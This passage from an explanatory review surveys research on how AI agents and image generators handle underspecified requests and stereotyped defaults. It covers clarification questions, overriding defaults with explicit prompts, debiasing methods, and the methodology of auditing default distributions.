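GPT-5.4 was the only agent that asked for clarification with any regularity, mainly when a question was missing nearly all its details. When only the limits were missing, which was the most common omission among the junior researchers, GPT-5.4 asked in at most 1.7 percent of cases and the other two agents never asked.

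The missing information made the reports much less useful. On ResearchQA, DR Tulu's average score for meeting the original request fell from 0.79 to 0.29. Its citations supported its claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem. One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs.

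In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption ("Assume") lost more quality than "Unaware" ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have noticed only the most serious gaps, so this result does not show that stating an assumption makes a report worse. The scores also measured how well a report answered the complete question, which the agent had not seen. A warning that let the reader spot a wrong assumption in the first paragraph and start again did not raise the score.

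### What clarification gains in long tasks

To measure what a question is worth, researchers need tasks where they know exactly what is missing. *LHAW* creates them from existing tests of agents that write code or use office software. A language model splits a task's instructions into pieces, such as the goal, a limit or the location of a file. It estimates how much each piece matters and how easily an agent could guess it:

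priority = importance × (1 − guessability)

The pipeline then deletes a piece or replaces it with something vague, such as "the file". Vague wording can be harder for agents than deletion because it may hide that anything is missing. The final set of 285 tasks uses only deletion. Agents try each altered task several times, which shows whether they always fail without the missing piece, sometimes succeed or can reliably work it out.

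The agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions and answered only questions about what was missing. The table shows the results for 100 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a test of how well agents use software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

| Model | Success without asking (%) | Success with asking (%) | Attempts with a question (%) | Points gained per question |
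|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47 | 78 | 73 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 72 | 63 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42 | 74 | 97 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39 | 71 | 73 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 65 | 50 | 0.15 |

All five models had solved at least 87 percent of the tasks with complete instructions, so asking questions recovered much, but not all, of the loss from incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. Asking often helped more in SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81 percent of attempts and its success rate rose from 69 to 91 percent, while Sonnet asked in 11 percent and gained nothing.

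Telling Sonnet how available the user was changed how often it asked questions. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts and scored 16.7 points higher on partial progress than it did without asking. With no such instruction, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The increase from 124 to 186 questions came with 6.6 more points, but the increase from 186 to 266 came with only 2.3 more.

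These figures show how many questions were asked, not how much time people spend on them. The simulated user also replied at once and knew the original instructions, whereas a real user might be in a meeting or not know the answer.

### When vaguer requests work better

Some details can be left out without making the result worse. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (April 2026), Akli, Cordy and colleagues removed one requirement from programming problems and gave the altered problems to ten models. On HumanEval, whose problems are only a few lines long, the share of problems solved fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, whose problems also include detailed input rules and worked examples, it fell by only 0.9 points.

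The average effect is small partly because the longer problems repeat information, so a model can often recover a missing rule from an example. Changes in both directions also partly cancel out. Across the ten models, removing a requirement from LiveCodeBench problems broke 387 solutions that had worked and fixed 294 that had not. Vaguer wording broke and fixed solutions in nearly equal numbers.

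Akli and colleagues argue that some details mislead a model by prompting a familiar but wrong solution. In one problem, the task was to find the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The correct method is to double the total length of the roads and subtract the length of the longest path through the network. The problem also included a maximum road length and a warning about very large numbers, and the model subtracted the longest single road instead. It answered 14 on the worked example instead of 11. After the researchers deleted the maximum road length, the model used the correct method.

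The example is plausible, but the evidence for a general effect is thin. The researchers highlight 47 cases in which a change helped at least two models and harmed none. With so many solutions improving and so many getting worse, some of these overlaps would occur by chance. If each model's improvements had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, vaguer wording would have helped two or more models on about 58 problems, and removing a requirement on about 30. The actual numbers were 69 and 27. The researchers also explained the improvements only after seeing which solutions had improved.

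Leaving out a detail often seems to do little harm when the rest of the request contains the same information. A model that asked about every missing detail would therefore ask many unnecessary questions.

### Training models to ask useful questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a model, Qwen3-8B, to ask questions before an image generator starts work. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description but volunteered nothing. It then wrote a final description for the image generator, and its reward was the share of hidden details it included.

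For each request, the researchers ran 32 conversations and reinforced the ones that recovered more details than average. A detail the model could guess without asking tended to appear in most of the 32 descriptions, so including it gave a conversation little advantage. This directed the training towards questions whose answers the model could not predict.

When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, training raised the share of those details it recovered from 27.7 to 78.2 percent. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6 percent and the original 14.8 percent, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better. Trained models that could decide when to stop asking tended to stop too early, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

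The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, who each tried to recreate six photographs. They could answer up to 15 questions per picture and stop whenever they liked. Participants answered 2.81 questions on average with the trained model and 4.90 with the original, and finished in about 440 seconds instead of 534. Pictures made with the trained model were also closer to the photographs. But the trained model's questions were longer, so participants and model exchanged about 267 words per picture instead of 195.

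Participants had the photograph in front of them, so every question had a correct answer. Someone who types "a doctor" often has no specific image in mind, and a question about the doctor's appearance would make them decide something they had not planned to decide. The experiment does not show whether people would welcome such questions.

Other projects aim to make each question more useful. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), two versions of a small model learned to ask questions about equally often, but only the version rewarded for recovering the missing fact gave consistently better answers afterwards. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) trains coding models with a limit on questions and counts each one separately, so a model cannot get around the limit by putting several in one message.

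*T2I-Copilot* (2025) handles unclear requests without further training by adding a language model to an image generator. The language model lists the unclear parts of a request and can either ask the user about them or fill them in itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a model estimate the value of each question before asking it. In simulated household tasks, this method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the user's preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to clarify, and it asked about a fifth as many questions.

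### How people respond to questions

People seem to like assistants that ask a few relevant questions, but the questions can also make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half answered two questions about their preferences before seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away.

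Those who answered questions were more satisfied and felt the assistant understood them better. They also spent less time reading the recommendation, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. They accepted more of the correct recommendations without changes, 76 percent compared with 61, but also more of the faulty ones, 52 percent compared with 39.

The researchers had planted the faults, and each broke a requirement visible on the screen. In one example, the user needed a smart lock within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommended a lock that fit their answer but would take two weeks to arrive. People accepted 60 percent of the faulty recommendations when the assistant had asked about the topic of the fault. They accepted 43 percent when the fault concerned another topic, not much more than people who had answered no questions. A question about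 one detail seems to have reassured people that the assistant had dealt with the whole topic.

Both groups saw the same number of faults by design, but in ordinary use good questions should prevent some. At the rates in this experiment, an assistant that asks questions would have to make at least a quarter fewer errors (0.39/0.52 = 0.75) to keep its users from accepting more errors than the other group.

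## Whether explicit instructions and corrections overcome a default

A common reply to complaints about defaults is that users can ask for something else, for example by typing "a female doctor" or mentioning Canada when they need Canadian law. This often works for text. When Okite and colleagues stated the user's location, nearly every chatbot answer fitted it. Image models are less dependable, particularly when a request contradicts a stereotype.

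### Requests for and against a stereotype

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image models follow requests that contradict their defaults as reliably as requests that agree with them. It uses three prompts for each scene.

| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "A mover helping with relocation" |
| Stereotype | "A man mover helping with relocation" |
| Anti-stereotype | "A woman mover helping with relocation" |

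Qwen-Image, an openly available model from Alibaba, drew a man for the neutral prompt. When the prompt asked for a woman, it still drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled. Teotia and colleagues' Can-It measure also tests whether a model produces a value on request, but it does not compare requests that fit a stereotype with requests that go against it.

The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of paired sentences for testing language models. GPT-5.4-mini turned the pairs into 4,705 candidate triplets, and Qwen-Image drew three pictures for each prompt from different random seeds. Two judge models then scored how strongly each picture showed the stereotype, from 0 to 5. The researchers used these scores to calculate which way the neutral picture leaned:

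lean = |neutral − anti-stereotype| − |neutral − stereotype|

Suppose the neutral picture scores 4, the stereotype picture 5 and the anti-stereotype picture 1. The lean is |4 − 1| − |4 − 5| = 2, and a positive result means the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype picture than to the anti-stereotype one. The researchers kept a triplet if its average lean was positive under either judge, which left 1,831 triplets.

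Qwen-Image showed the stereotype in 52 percent of the neutral pictures and its opposite in 5 percent. These figures don't estimate how it handles ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenes with a stereotyped default. Some triplets also passed this selection by chance. When the researchers generated new pictures for a sample of triplets, 61 percent of the kept triplets still leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 9 percent of the rejected ones.

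### How often the requests succeeded

To test the explicit requests, a judge model chose which of the two values each picture showed, or "neither", without being told which prompt produced it. The table groups the scenes by how many of their three neutral pictures showed the stereotype, and gives the percentage of explicit requests that succeeded in each group.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Qwen-Image, for the stereotype | Qwen-Image, against it | Stable Diffusion 3, for the stereotype | Stable Diffusion 3, against it |
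|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
| One or two | 80.9 | 53.3 | 76.5 | 37.2 |
| All three | 97.3 | 53.5 | 96.4 | 37.8 |

In scenes where Qwen-Image's default was strongest, 97 percent of requests for the stereotype succeeded, compared with 54 percent of requests against it. The gap was even wider in Stable Diffusion 3, although the researchers had selected the scenes using Qwen-Image alone.

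The 97 percent figure exaggerates how well the model follows instructions, because a model that ignored the word "man" would still draw a man almost every time by default. The 54 percent figure is more informative. None of the neutral pictures in that group showed the anti-stereotype, so naming it had a large effect, but it still failed nearly half the time.

Anti-stereotype prompts were no less likely to succeed when a scene had a strong default. They succeeded less often in scenes without a default, probably because many of those scenes involve attributes that are hard to draw. The default mainly affected what the picture showed when a prompt failed. In the scenes with the strongest defaults, 31 percent of Qwen-Image's pictures for anti-stereotype prompts showed the stereotype instead, compared with 3 percent in scenes without a default.

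If every attempt had a 54 percent chance of success, a user would need about two attempts on average. But the chance varies between requests, and someone who asks Qwen-Image for a female mover might try many times and never get one.

Models can follow simpler requests much more reliably. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, Stable Diffusion followed nearly every caption that stated a worker's sex. IMPLICIT-Bench includes harder contrasts, such as a "smart" and a "dumb" chess player, so its results do not mean that half of all requests for a female doctor would fail.

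### What the judge models could see

The results above use Qwen3-VL as the judge. It found the stereotype in 52.5 percent of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures, while GPT-5.4 found it in 37.0 percent. The two judges gave the same answer for 77 percent of all pictures and opposite values for 0.8 percent. They disagreed mostly about when to answer "neither", which GPT-5.4 did for 60 percent of the neutral pictures and Qwen3-VL for 42 percent.

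The choice of judge therefore changes the default rate considerably but the override result less. When GPT-5.4 both grouped the scenes and labelled the pictures, 97.0 percent of requests for the stereotype succeeded in the scenes with the strongest default, compared with 59.4 percent of requests against it.

Some attributes cannot be read from a picture. One triplet asks for a gay or straight man painting in a studio, and another for a person with or without autism at a birthday party. Dai and colleagues looked for such cases by checking whether both explicit prompts succeeded from the same seed. Both succeeded at most 12 percent of the time for socioeconomic status, disability, sexual orientation and nationality, compared with about half the time for gender. The judges also answered "neither" for more than 70 percent of the neutral pictures in these four categories, so a low rate of stereotypes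 in them does not show that the model avoids stereotypes. Leaving these categories out barely changes the main result, at 97.3 and 54.2 percent.

Twelve student volunteers from the research group also rated pictures from 100 triplets. Their scores averaged 3.78 for the stereotype prompts, 3.17 for the neutral ones and 1.60 for the anti-stereotype ones. Like the judge models, the volunteers scored the neutral pictures much closer to the stereotype pictures than to the anti-stereotype ones.

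### Newer commercial models

Dai and colleagues also gave the neutral prompts to OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. On the scale from 0 to 5, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 for stereotypes, slightly above Qwen-Image's 3.39, although 99.6 percent of its pictures matched their prompts. Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16, but it returned no picture for 21.2 percent of all requests and 44.0 percent of those about race, so its average covers a different set of prompts. The override test did not include either model, so these scores do not show how well they follow a request that contradicts a stereotype.

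Evidence from clocks suggests that current models vary widely in their ability to override a default when instructed. Advertisements usually show watches at 10:10, and image models tend to do the same. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 20 current commercial models for pictures of three clocks set to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The position of the hands shows objectively whether a model followed the instruction, although AI models did most of the clock reading.

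| Request | All three clocks correct (%) | All three clocks at 10:10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69 |
| Times in digits | 34 | 21 |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30 | 18 |
| The same words with a drawn diagram | 75 | 2 |

The last row leaves out two models that could not accept the diagram. Two versions of GPT 2.5 drew every clock correctly when the prompt gave the time in digits. Flux.2 Max, Flux.2 Pro and MAI Image 2.5 drew every clock at 10:10, whether the prompt gave no time, gave it in digits or described the hands.

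The strength of the default does not explain these differences. Seedream 5 Pro set 24 of 27 clocks to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but followed every request written in digits. Ideogram 4.5 set only 6 of 27 clocks to 10:10, yet none of its nine pictures showed all three requested times correctly. In an earlier trial, some models printed the requested time on the dial while the hands stayed at 10:10.

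The diagram often helped, but more precise wording did not help overall. With the diagram, MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures out of nine to nine out of nine. The diagram also made some clocks look flatter and more like the drawing, and users would have to find or make a diagram themselves. Clock hands need exact angles, so the results are little evidence of whether the same models would draw a woman as a mover.

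### Side effects of naming an attribute

A model can follow an instruction about one attribute and also change another. *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that SDXL Turbo, an older model, drew women for 51 percent of requests for a tennis player. When the prompt specified a South Asian player, the share of women fell to 22 percent. A user who wants a South Asian woman therefore needs to specify both ethnicity and gender.

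*Aligned but Stereotypical?* reports a similar effect across eight image models. Prompts that named one demographic attribute, such as sex, produced images more skewed on other attributes than prompts that named only an occupation. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

Requests for several people are harder because a model has to give each person the right attributes. Luo and colleagues found that older models could draw a white husband with an East Asian wife but failed with an East Asian husband and a white wife. Michigan Public reported that in a 2023 experiment with Midjourney, Oxford researchers easily got pictures of Black African doctors and of suffering white children separately, but had trouble getting both in one picture. The Ethox Centre, a bioethics centre at Oxford, describes one prompt for a Black African doctor helping white children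 that produced a picture of a white doctor helping Black children.

### Corrections after the first result

Users can also ask for changes to a picture they already have. *MTEdit* (2026) tested series of four edits, in which GPT Image 2's average score for following instructions fell from 9.86 to 7.72. Once a picture scored below 6, all its later edits counted as zero. The decline therefore reflects failures accumulating over a series, and the fourth edit may not be much harder than the first on its own.

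An edit can also change things the user wanted to keep. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) used three open models to edit 84 portraits, balanced across seven racial groups. The 20 instructions included depicting the person as a doctor or a cleaner, and none called for a different race or skin tone. Judge models rated the skin as lighter in 62 to 71 percent of the edited portraits, depending on the editing model. The share was 72 to 75 percent for portraits of Indian and Black people and 44 percent for portraits of white people. Human raters saw less lightening on average but also found differences between racial groups.

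Seo and colleagues then added a description of the person's skin, hair and facial features to each instruction. They report that with FLUX.2 this reduced unwanted changes of race by 1.48 points for Black portraits and 0.06 for white ones, on a scale from 1 to 5. A reduction is plausible, but the reported sizes are hard to accept because they average 0.87 points across the seven groups, while the model's average score started only 0.62 points above the minimum.

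In text conversations, a model's early assumption can persist after the user adds more information. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) gave 15 models their instructions either all at once or over several messages. Performance was 39 percent lower on average when the instructions were spread out, partly because the models relied too heavily on early guesses.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that the simulated users contributed to this result by not correcting the models' wrong assumptions. Models often treated the next piece of information as confirmation that their assumptions were right. Rewriting the users' messages to make their intentions clearer recovered much of the lost performance.

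Research cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) found that language models can often correct a mistake when told where it is. Someone who writes "You used American rules, but I live in Canada" therefore probably has a better chance of getting a correct answer than someone who only mentions Toronto.

### Rebalanced data and fine-tuning

With overrides, each user has to correct the default, whereas a developer can change it for everyone. One way is to rebalance the training data by counting how often each value appears with a word, then adding pictures of the rarer value or giving the existing ones more weight. In the earlier example of 100 mechanics, 56 pictures of men and about 6 of women had captions that did not mention sex, so each of those pictures of women would have to count about nine times to even out the two groups. This requires retraining the model, and so much repetition could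 teach it to reproduce those few pictures too closely.

Adding more pictures of an underrepresented group may not break a model's learned association between that group and particular situations. Luo and colleagues compared favourable and unfavourable prompts, such as "rich" and "poor". A model that draws too many white people for both may simply have seen too few pictures of other people, but one that draws too many for "rich" and too few for "poor" has learned an association between race and wealth. All eight models they tested leaned towards the second pattern.

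Fine-tuning adjusts an already trained model. *LightFair* (2025) changes only the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the part that converts a prompt into numbers called embeddings. A neutral prompt's embedding may be closer to pictures of one group than another, so the training makes these distances more equal. This can reduce image quality, so the model uses the altered encoder during only part of image generation. The results of such adjustments can also depend on the guidance scale, as Kim and colleagues found with other methods.

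Luo and colleagues compared one fine-tuning method with two that change the prompt. They scored how closely the default distribution matched a reference distribution based on world population and American workforce data. Fine-tuning raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 86.6 to 92.3, while the better prompt method reached 93.4. These scores are inflated, because the formula would give about 85 to a model that drew only men when the reference distribution was half women.

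### Prompt rewriting and embedding steering

Dai and colleagues tested prompt rewriting, which many providers already use, and embedding steering, neither of which changes the trained model. Without information about the stereotype, the language model that rewrote the prompts expanded the mover prompt with details such as "dressed in work attire". When the researchers supplied the stereotype, it added "regardless of gender".

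Embedding steering changes the prompt's embeddings directly:

new embedding = neutral + α × (anti-stereotype − stereotype)

Each term in the formula is a text embedding. Subtracting the embedding for "a man mover helping with relocation" from the one for "a woman mover helping with relocation" gives a direction from man to woman. The researchers set α to 2, so they added twice this difference to the neutral prompt's embedding.

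They scored each resulting picture on how stereotyped it was and whether it matched the neutral prompt. A picture that did not match received 0. One that did received 100 × (1 − b/5), where b is its stereotype score, so a matching picture with a stereotype score of 2 received 60. Qwen-Image averaged 27.4 before any changes.

| Method | Average stereotype score (0–5) | Pictures matching the prompt (%) | Change in combined score |
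|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 87.5 | – |
| Rewriting without the stereotype | 3.01 | 76.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewriting with a retrieved stereotype | 2.85 | 77.1 | +2.9 |
| Rewriting with the correct stereotype | 2.60 | 80.4 | +8.6 |
| Steering with the correct stereotype | 1.99 | 67.5 | +9.5 |

The best method gained 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the stereotype, but no method gained more than 2.9 when it had to retrieve the stereotype from the benchmark's list. Retrieval found the correct one for only 40 percent of prompts. For a new request, the list might not contain a correct entry. When the researchers tested this case by removing the correct entry, every method scored below the unmodified model. Steering was particularly harmful, lowering the share of pictures that matched the prompt by 20 percentage points.

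The gains also depend on the judge. Qwen3-VL both rewrote the prompts and scored the pictures. When InternVL3 judged a subset of the benchmark instead, the stereotype scores still fell, but no method significantly improved the combined score. A picture can also get full marks by contradicting the stereotype, so a generator that drew only women as movers could get a perfect score, even though drawing only women is as narrow a default as drawing only men.

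*Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025) shows that such overcorrection can happen. When researchers changed the prompts to reduce bias, the share of women in Grok-2's images of chief executives went from 0 to 100 percent, and the nurses in Stable Diffusion XL Turbo's images went from all white to all Black. FLUX.1-dev's nurses remained all female and mostly white. Each combination had only about ten images, but these shifts are too large to be noise alone.

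### Adaptive instructions and other recent methods

FairPro, the method proposed in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, changes the system prompt for each request. The language model inside the image generator first identifies stereotypes the request might evoke. It then writes instructions to vary the attributes the user left open and preserve those the user specified.

FairPro reduced bias in two image models when prompts named only an occupation. On a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (maximum skew), the bias score fell from 0.859 to 0.804 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.746 in SANA 1.5. A fixed instruction to be fair raised the score in both models, and rewriting the user's prompt while keeping the original system prompt made little difference.

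The side effects were small. The extra step increased computing time by 5 percent in Qwen-Image and 23 percent in SANA, and SANA's pictures matched their prompts slightly less closely. But both models remained heavily skewed, and the results for age barely improved.

*FairFlow* (2026) tested another method on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. The method had the best average fairness score in the comparison, but there was a trade-off between fairness and image fidelity. A competing method preserved image quality well but made the defaults only slightly fairer.

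## How to measure a default

A developer that has tried to correct a default needs to know whether the correction worked, and a company choosing between two models may want to know how their defaults differ. Both need an audit, which estimates a default distribution from repeated runs. The auditor chooses requests, runs each one many times on the system people use, labels the outputs, summarises the distribution, compares it with a reference distribution and reports the uncertainty. The auditor's choices at any step can change the result.

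### Choosing the requests

The requests should resemble what people type, because small changes in wording can reverse a default. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, gave four descriptions of an unspecified person to two commercial models, 400 times each, and asked for a photorealistic picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures that software labelled as showing a man.

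| Request | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |

GPT Image 1.5 almost always drew men for "a human being" but mostly drew women for "someone", so an auditor who tried only one of these requests would reach a conclusion that depended on which one they chose. The average for the four requests, 70.6 percent men, does not show this difference.

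The prompt's wording also affects the measured default for occupations. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a man for 82.1 percent of 67 occupations when the prompt named the occupation, but for 65.7 percent when it described the role.

The best requests depend on what the audit is for. In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) took 25 prompts from the lecture topics of university courses, so their results concern pictures a lecturer might make. A furniture shop would care more about objects. Teotia and colleagues found that image models tended to draw wooden tables when the prompt named no material, although they could draw glass ones on request.

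### Running the deployed system

Each run should pass through the same steps as a customer's request, including any prompt revision. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) changed the random seed for each repeat of a prompt and had the language model rewrite the prompt again, so its results also reflect the variation between rewrites.

Results from an API may not hold for an app built on the same model, because the app can add its own system prompt or use saved information about the user. The auditor should therefore start a new conversation for each run and record the date, the model version, the settings and any refusals.

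If auditors pick requests because their first results looked skewed, measuring the skew from the same pictures exaggerates it, since some requests will have looked skewed by chance. When Dai and colleagues generated new pictures for 300 of the prompt sets they had selected for IMPLICIT-Bench, the average lean towards the stereotype fell from 1.73 to 1.20. Auditors can avoid the problem by choosing requests with one batch of pictures and measuring the default with another.

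### Labelling the outputs

People in generated pictures have no sex or race beyond what the picture suggests, so a label records how they look to the person or program that applies it. Entezami and colleagues had two people agree on each label and let them record that someone looked androgynous or was not clearly visible, whereas software is often limited to "man" and "woman".

Balestri used DeepFace, a free program for analysing faces. Gupta and Brown (2026) also used it in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, an audit of four versions of Stable Diffusion. One of the two researchers checked 50 of their 8,100 pictures and agreed with the software on 48. Because the sample was so small, that result is consistent with an error rate anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 percent.

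Even a low error rate matters when one value is rare:

measured share of women = (true share of women × rate of correct labels for women) + (true share of men × rate of wrong labels for men)

Suppose the software mislabels 4 percent of women and 4 percent of men. If women make up 5 percent of the pictures, the measured share of women is (0.05 × 0.96) + (0.95 × 0.04) = 0.086, or 8.6 percent. If a generator draws only men, the software still labels 4 percent of them as women, and the chance that it labels at least one of 20 pictures as a woman is 56 percent. A measure of whether a value ever appears is therefore very sensitive to labelling errors.

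Race labels are harder to interpret. DeepFace classed about 96 percent of the people generated by Gemini and 97 percent of those generated by GPT Image as white, but Balestri's colour measurements showed that the people generated by Gemini had darker and more varied skin. A race label can hide such differences in skin tone. Colour measurements are also imperfect because makeup and lighting change them.

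A judge model can also mislead an auditor about whether a system is improving. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) studied the attractiveness of faces that 27 image generators produced from prompts that never mentioned appearance. By their automated measures, the gap in attractiveness between generated faces and photographs of real people shrank from 1.15 standard deviations for GPT Image 1.5 to 0.65 for GPT Image 2. Human raters saw little change, with gaps of 2.06 and 1.81 points on a seven-point scale. Between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, the gap shrank by the automated measures but grew in the human ratings.

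The researchers also checked whether the automated measures were biased towards white faces by applying them to photographs of real people. On one measure, white faces scored 0.23 standard deviations above Black faces in the photographs and 0.61 above in the generated pictures. Bias in the measure can explain part of the gap in the generated pictures, but probably not all of it. Auditors can check other labels the same way, by testing the software on pictures from each group before relying on it to compare groups.

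Judges also differ in how often they decline to label a picture, as the two judges for IMPLICIT-Bench did. Yin and colleagues leave unclear pictures out of the shares but report how many there were. Without that number, a reader cannot tell whether a default changed or the pictures became harder to label.

### Summarising the distribution

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) is a useful worked example. It compares 4o image generation, the image generator built into GPT-4o, with DALL-E 3. OpenAI has since replaced both, so the figures are out of date.

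OpenAI used underspecified requests for single people, such as "a doctor", and for groups, such as three construction workers. It ran each request 20 times and reported three figures for each attribute. One was the overall share of each value. Another, the frequency of heterogeneous outputs, was the percentage of requests that produced more than one value in 20 runs. The last was entropy, on a scale where 0 means that every output has the same value and 1 means that all values are equally common:

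normalised entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k / log K

Here p_k is the share of outputs with value k, and K is the number of possible values. OpenAI reported these results for gender:

| Requests | Model | Male (%) | Entropy | Requests with more than one gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single people | DALL-E 3 | 86 | 0.17 | 35 |
| Single people | 4o image generation | 79 | 0.27 | 46 |
| Groups | DALL-E 3 | 61 | 0.82 | 95 |
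| Groups | 4o image generation | 56 | 0.95 | 100 |

The entropy of 0.27 looks too low for single people who were 79 percent male and 21 percent female. With only two values, log K is 1 in base 2, and the entropy of the overall split is

−(0.79 log₂ 0.79 + 0.21 log₂ 0.21) = 0.74

The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated entropy for each request and then averaged the results, though it does not describe the averaging. If so, single requests were far more skewed than the total, since an entropy of 0.27 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5. In an extreme case, a model could draw only men for 79 requests and only women for 21 others. The total would still be 79 to 21, but the average entropy would be 0.

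The last column supports the same conclusion and does not depend on how OpenAI averaged the entropy. If every request had produced a man 79 percent of the time, about 99 percent of requests would have produced both genders in 20 runs (1 − 0.79^20 − 0.21^20). Only 46 percent did, so more than half of the requests produced the same gender every time. Most group requests, by contrast, must have been fairly balanced individually, because an overall split of 56 to 44 has an entropy of 0.99, close to the 0.95 that OpenAI reported.

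The distinction matters to users because someone who asks for a doctor gets a picture from the distribution for doctors, not from the total. A model that always drew doctors as men and nurses as women could look balanced between men and women overall.

The percentage of requests with more than one value also depends on how many times the auditor runs each request. A value with a 5 percent chance of appearing in each run has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95^20) of appearing at least once in 20 runs. The table shows how likely an auditor is to see both values of a two-valued attribute.

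| Chance of the rarer value (%) | Entropy | Both appear in 10 runs (%) | Both appear in 20 runs (%) | Both appear in 100 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 10 | 18 | 63 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 40 | 64 | 99 |
| 21 | 0.74 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A model could therefore appear to improve just because the auditor used 100 runs instead of 20. With 20 runs, the measure also barely distinguishes a 79–21 split from an even one. It is good at detecting requests whose outputs almost never vary, but entropy is better for comparing requests whose outputs do vary. Labelling errors can raise both measures, and OpenAI did not report an error rate for its labels.

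### Choosing a reference distribution

Entropy measures spread but ignores which value is common. If a generator switched from 80 percent men to 80 percent women, its entropy would stay the same. Total variation distance does detect the switch, because it compares two distributions value by value:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

P(k) is the share of value k in the outputs and Q(k) is its share in the reference distribution. The total variation distance is the share of outputs that would need a different value for the two distributions to match. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, and is 0.6 in the example. When Yin and colleagues compared the colours that pairs of models chose, they found 67 cases out of 1,152 in which entropy had hardly changed but the total variation distance was at least 0.3.

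The distance depends on which of several references the auditor chooses. The next table uses the shares of women from Gupta and Brown's audit and the American workforce figures they used.

| Occupation and model | Women in pictures (%) | Women in US workforce (%) | Distance from equal shares | Distance from US workforce | Distance from world population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 2 | 9 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
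| Social worker, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22 | 82 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Hair stylist, SDXL | 31 | 92 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The default for pilots is the furthest from equal shares of men and women, and the default for hair stylists is the closest. The order reverses when the defaults are compared with the workforce. Comparing them with the world's population gives almost the same distances for gender as equal shares, because about half of the population is women.

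Even the workforce figure can be uncertain. Gupta and Brown note that "cleaner" could refer to janitors, who are about 29 percent women in the United States, or to maids and housekeepers, who are about 89 percent women. Women made up 8 to 20 percent of the cleaners the models drew, which is 9 to 21 percentage points below the figure for janitors and 69 to 81 points below the figure for maids and housekeepers.

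For race, equal shares differ from shares of the world's population, and the choice of categories also affects the result. OpenAI sorted people into seven groups, including East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian. When 4o image generation drew one person, that person was white 67 percent of the time, Black 19 percent of the time and in one of the three Asian groups 4 percent of the time. The distance from equal shares is 0.57. If the auditor merges the three Asian groups into one, the distance falls to 0.47, although the pictures are the same. Black people also go from overrepresented to underrepresented, because 19 percent is above an equal share of seven groups (14 percent) but below an equal share of five (20 percent).

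The main problem with the default, compared with the world's population, is that it includes too few Asian people. More than half of humanity lives in East, South and Southeast Asia, so the distance between the default and the world's population is at least 0.46 whatever the shares of the other groups.

In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors need to justify a reference before using it to judge fairness. They asked six language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and 77 to 100 percent of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0 percent of actual American chief executives and 49.8 percent of the country's population. The models' share of women is high compared with either reference, but the smallest gap is 44 percentage points for chief executives and only 27 for the population.

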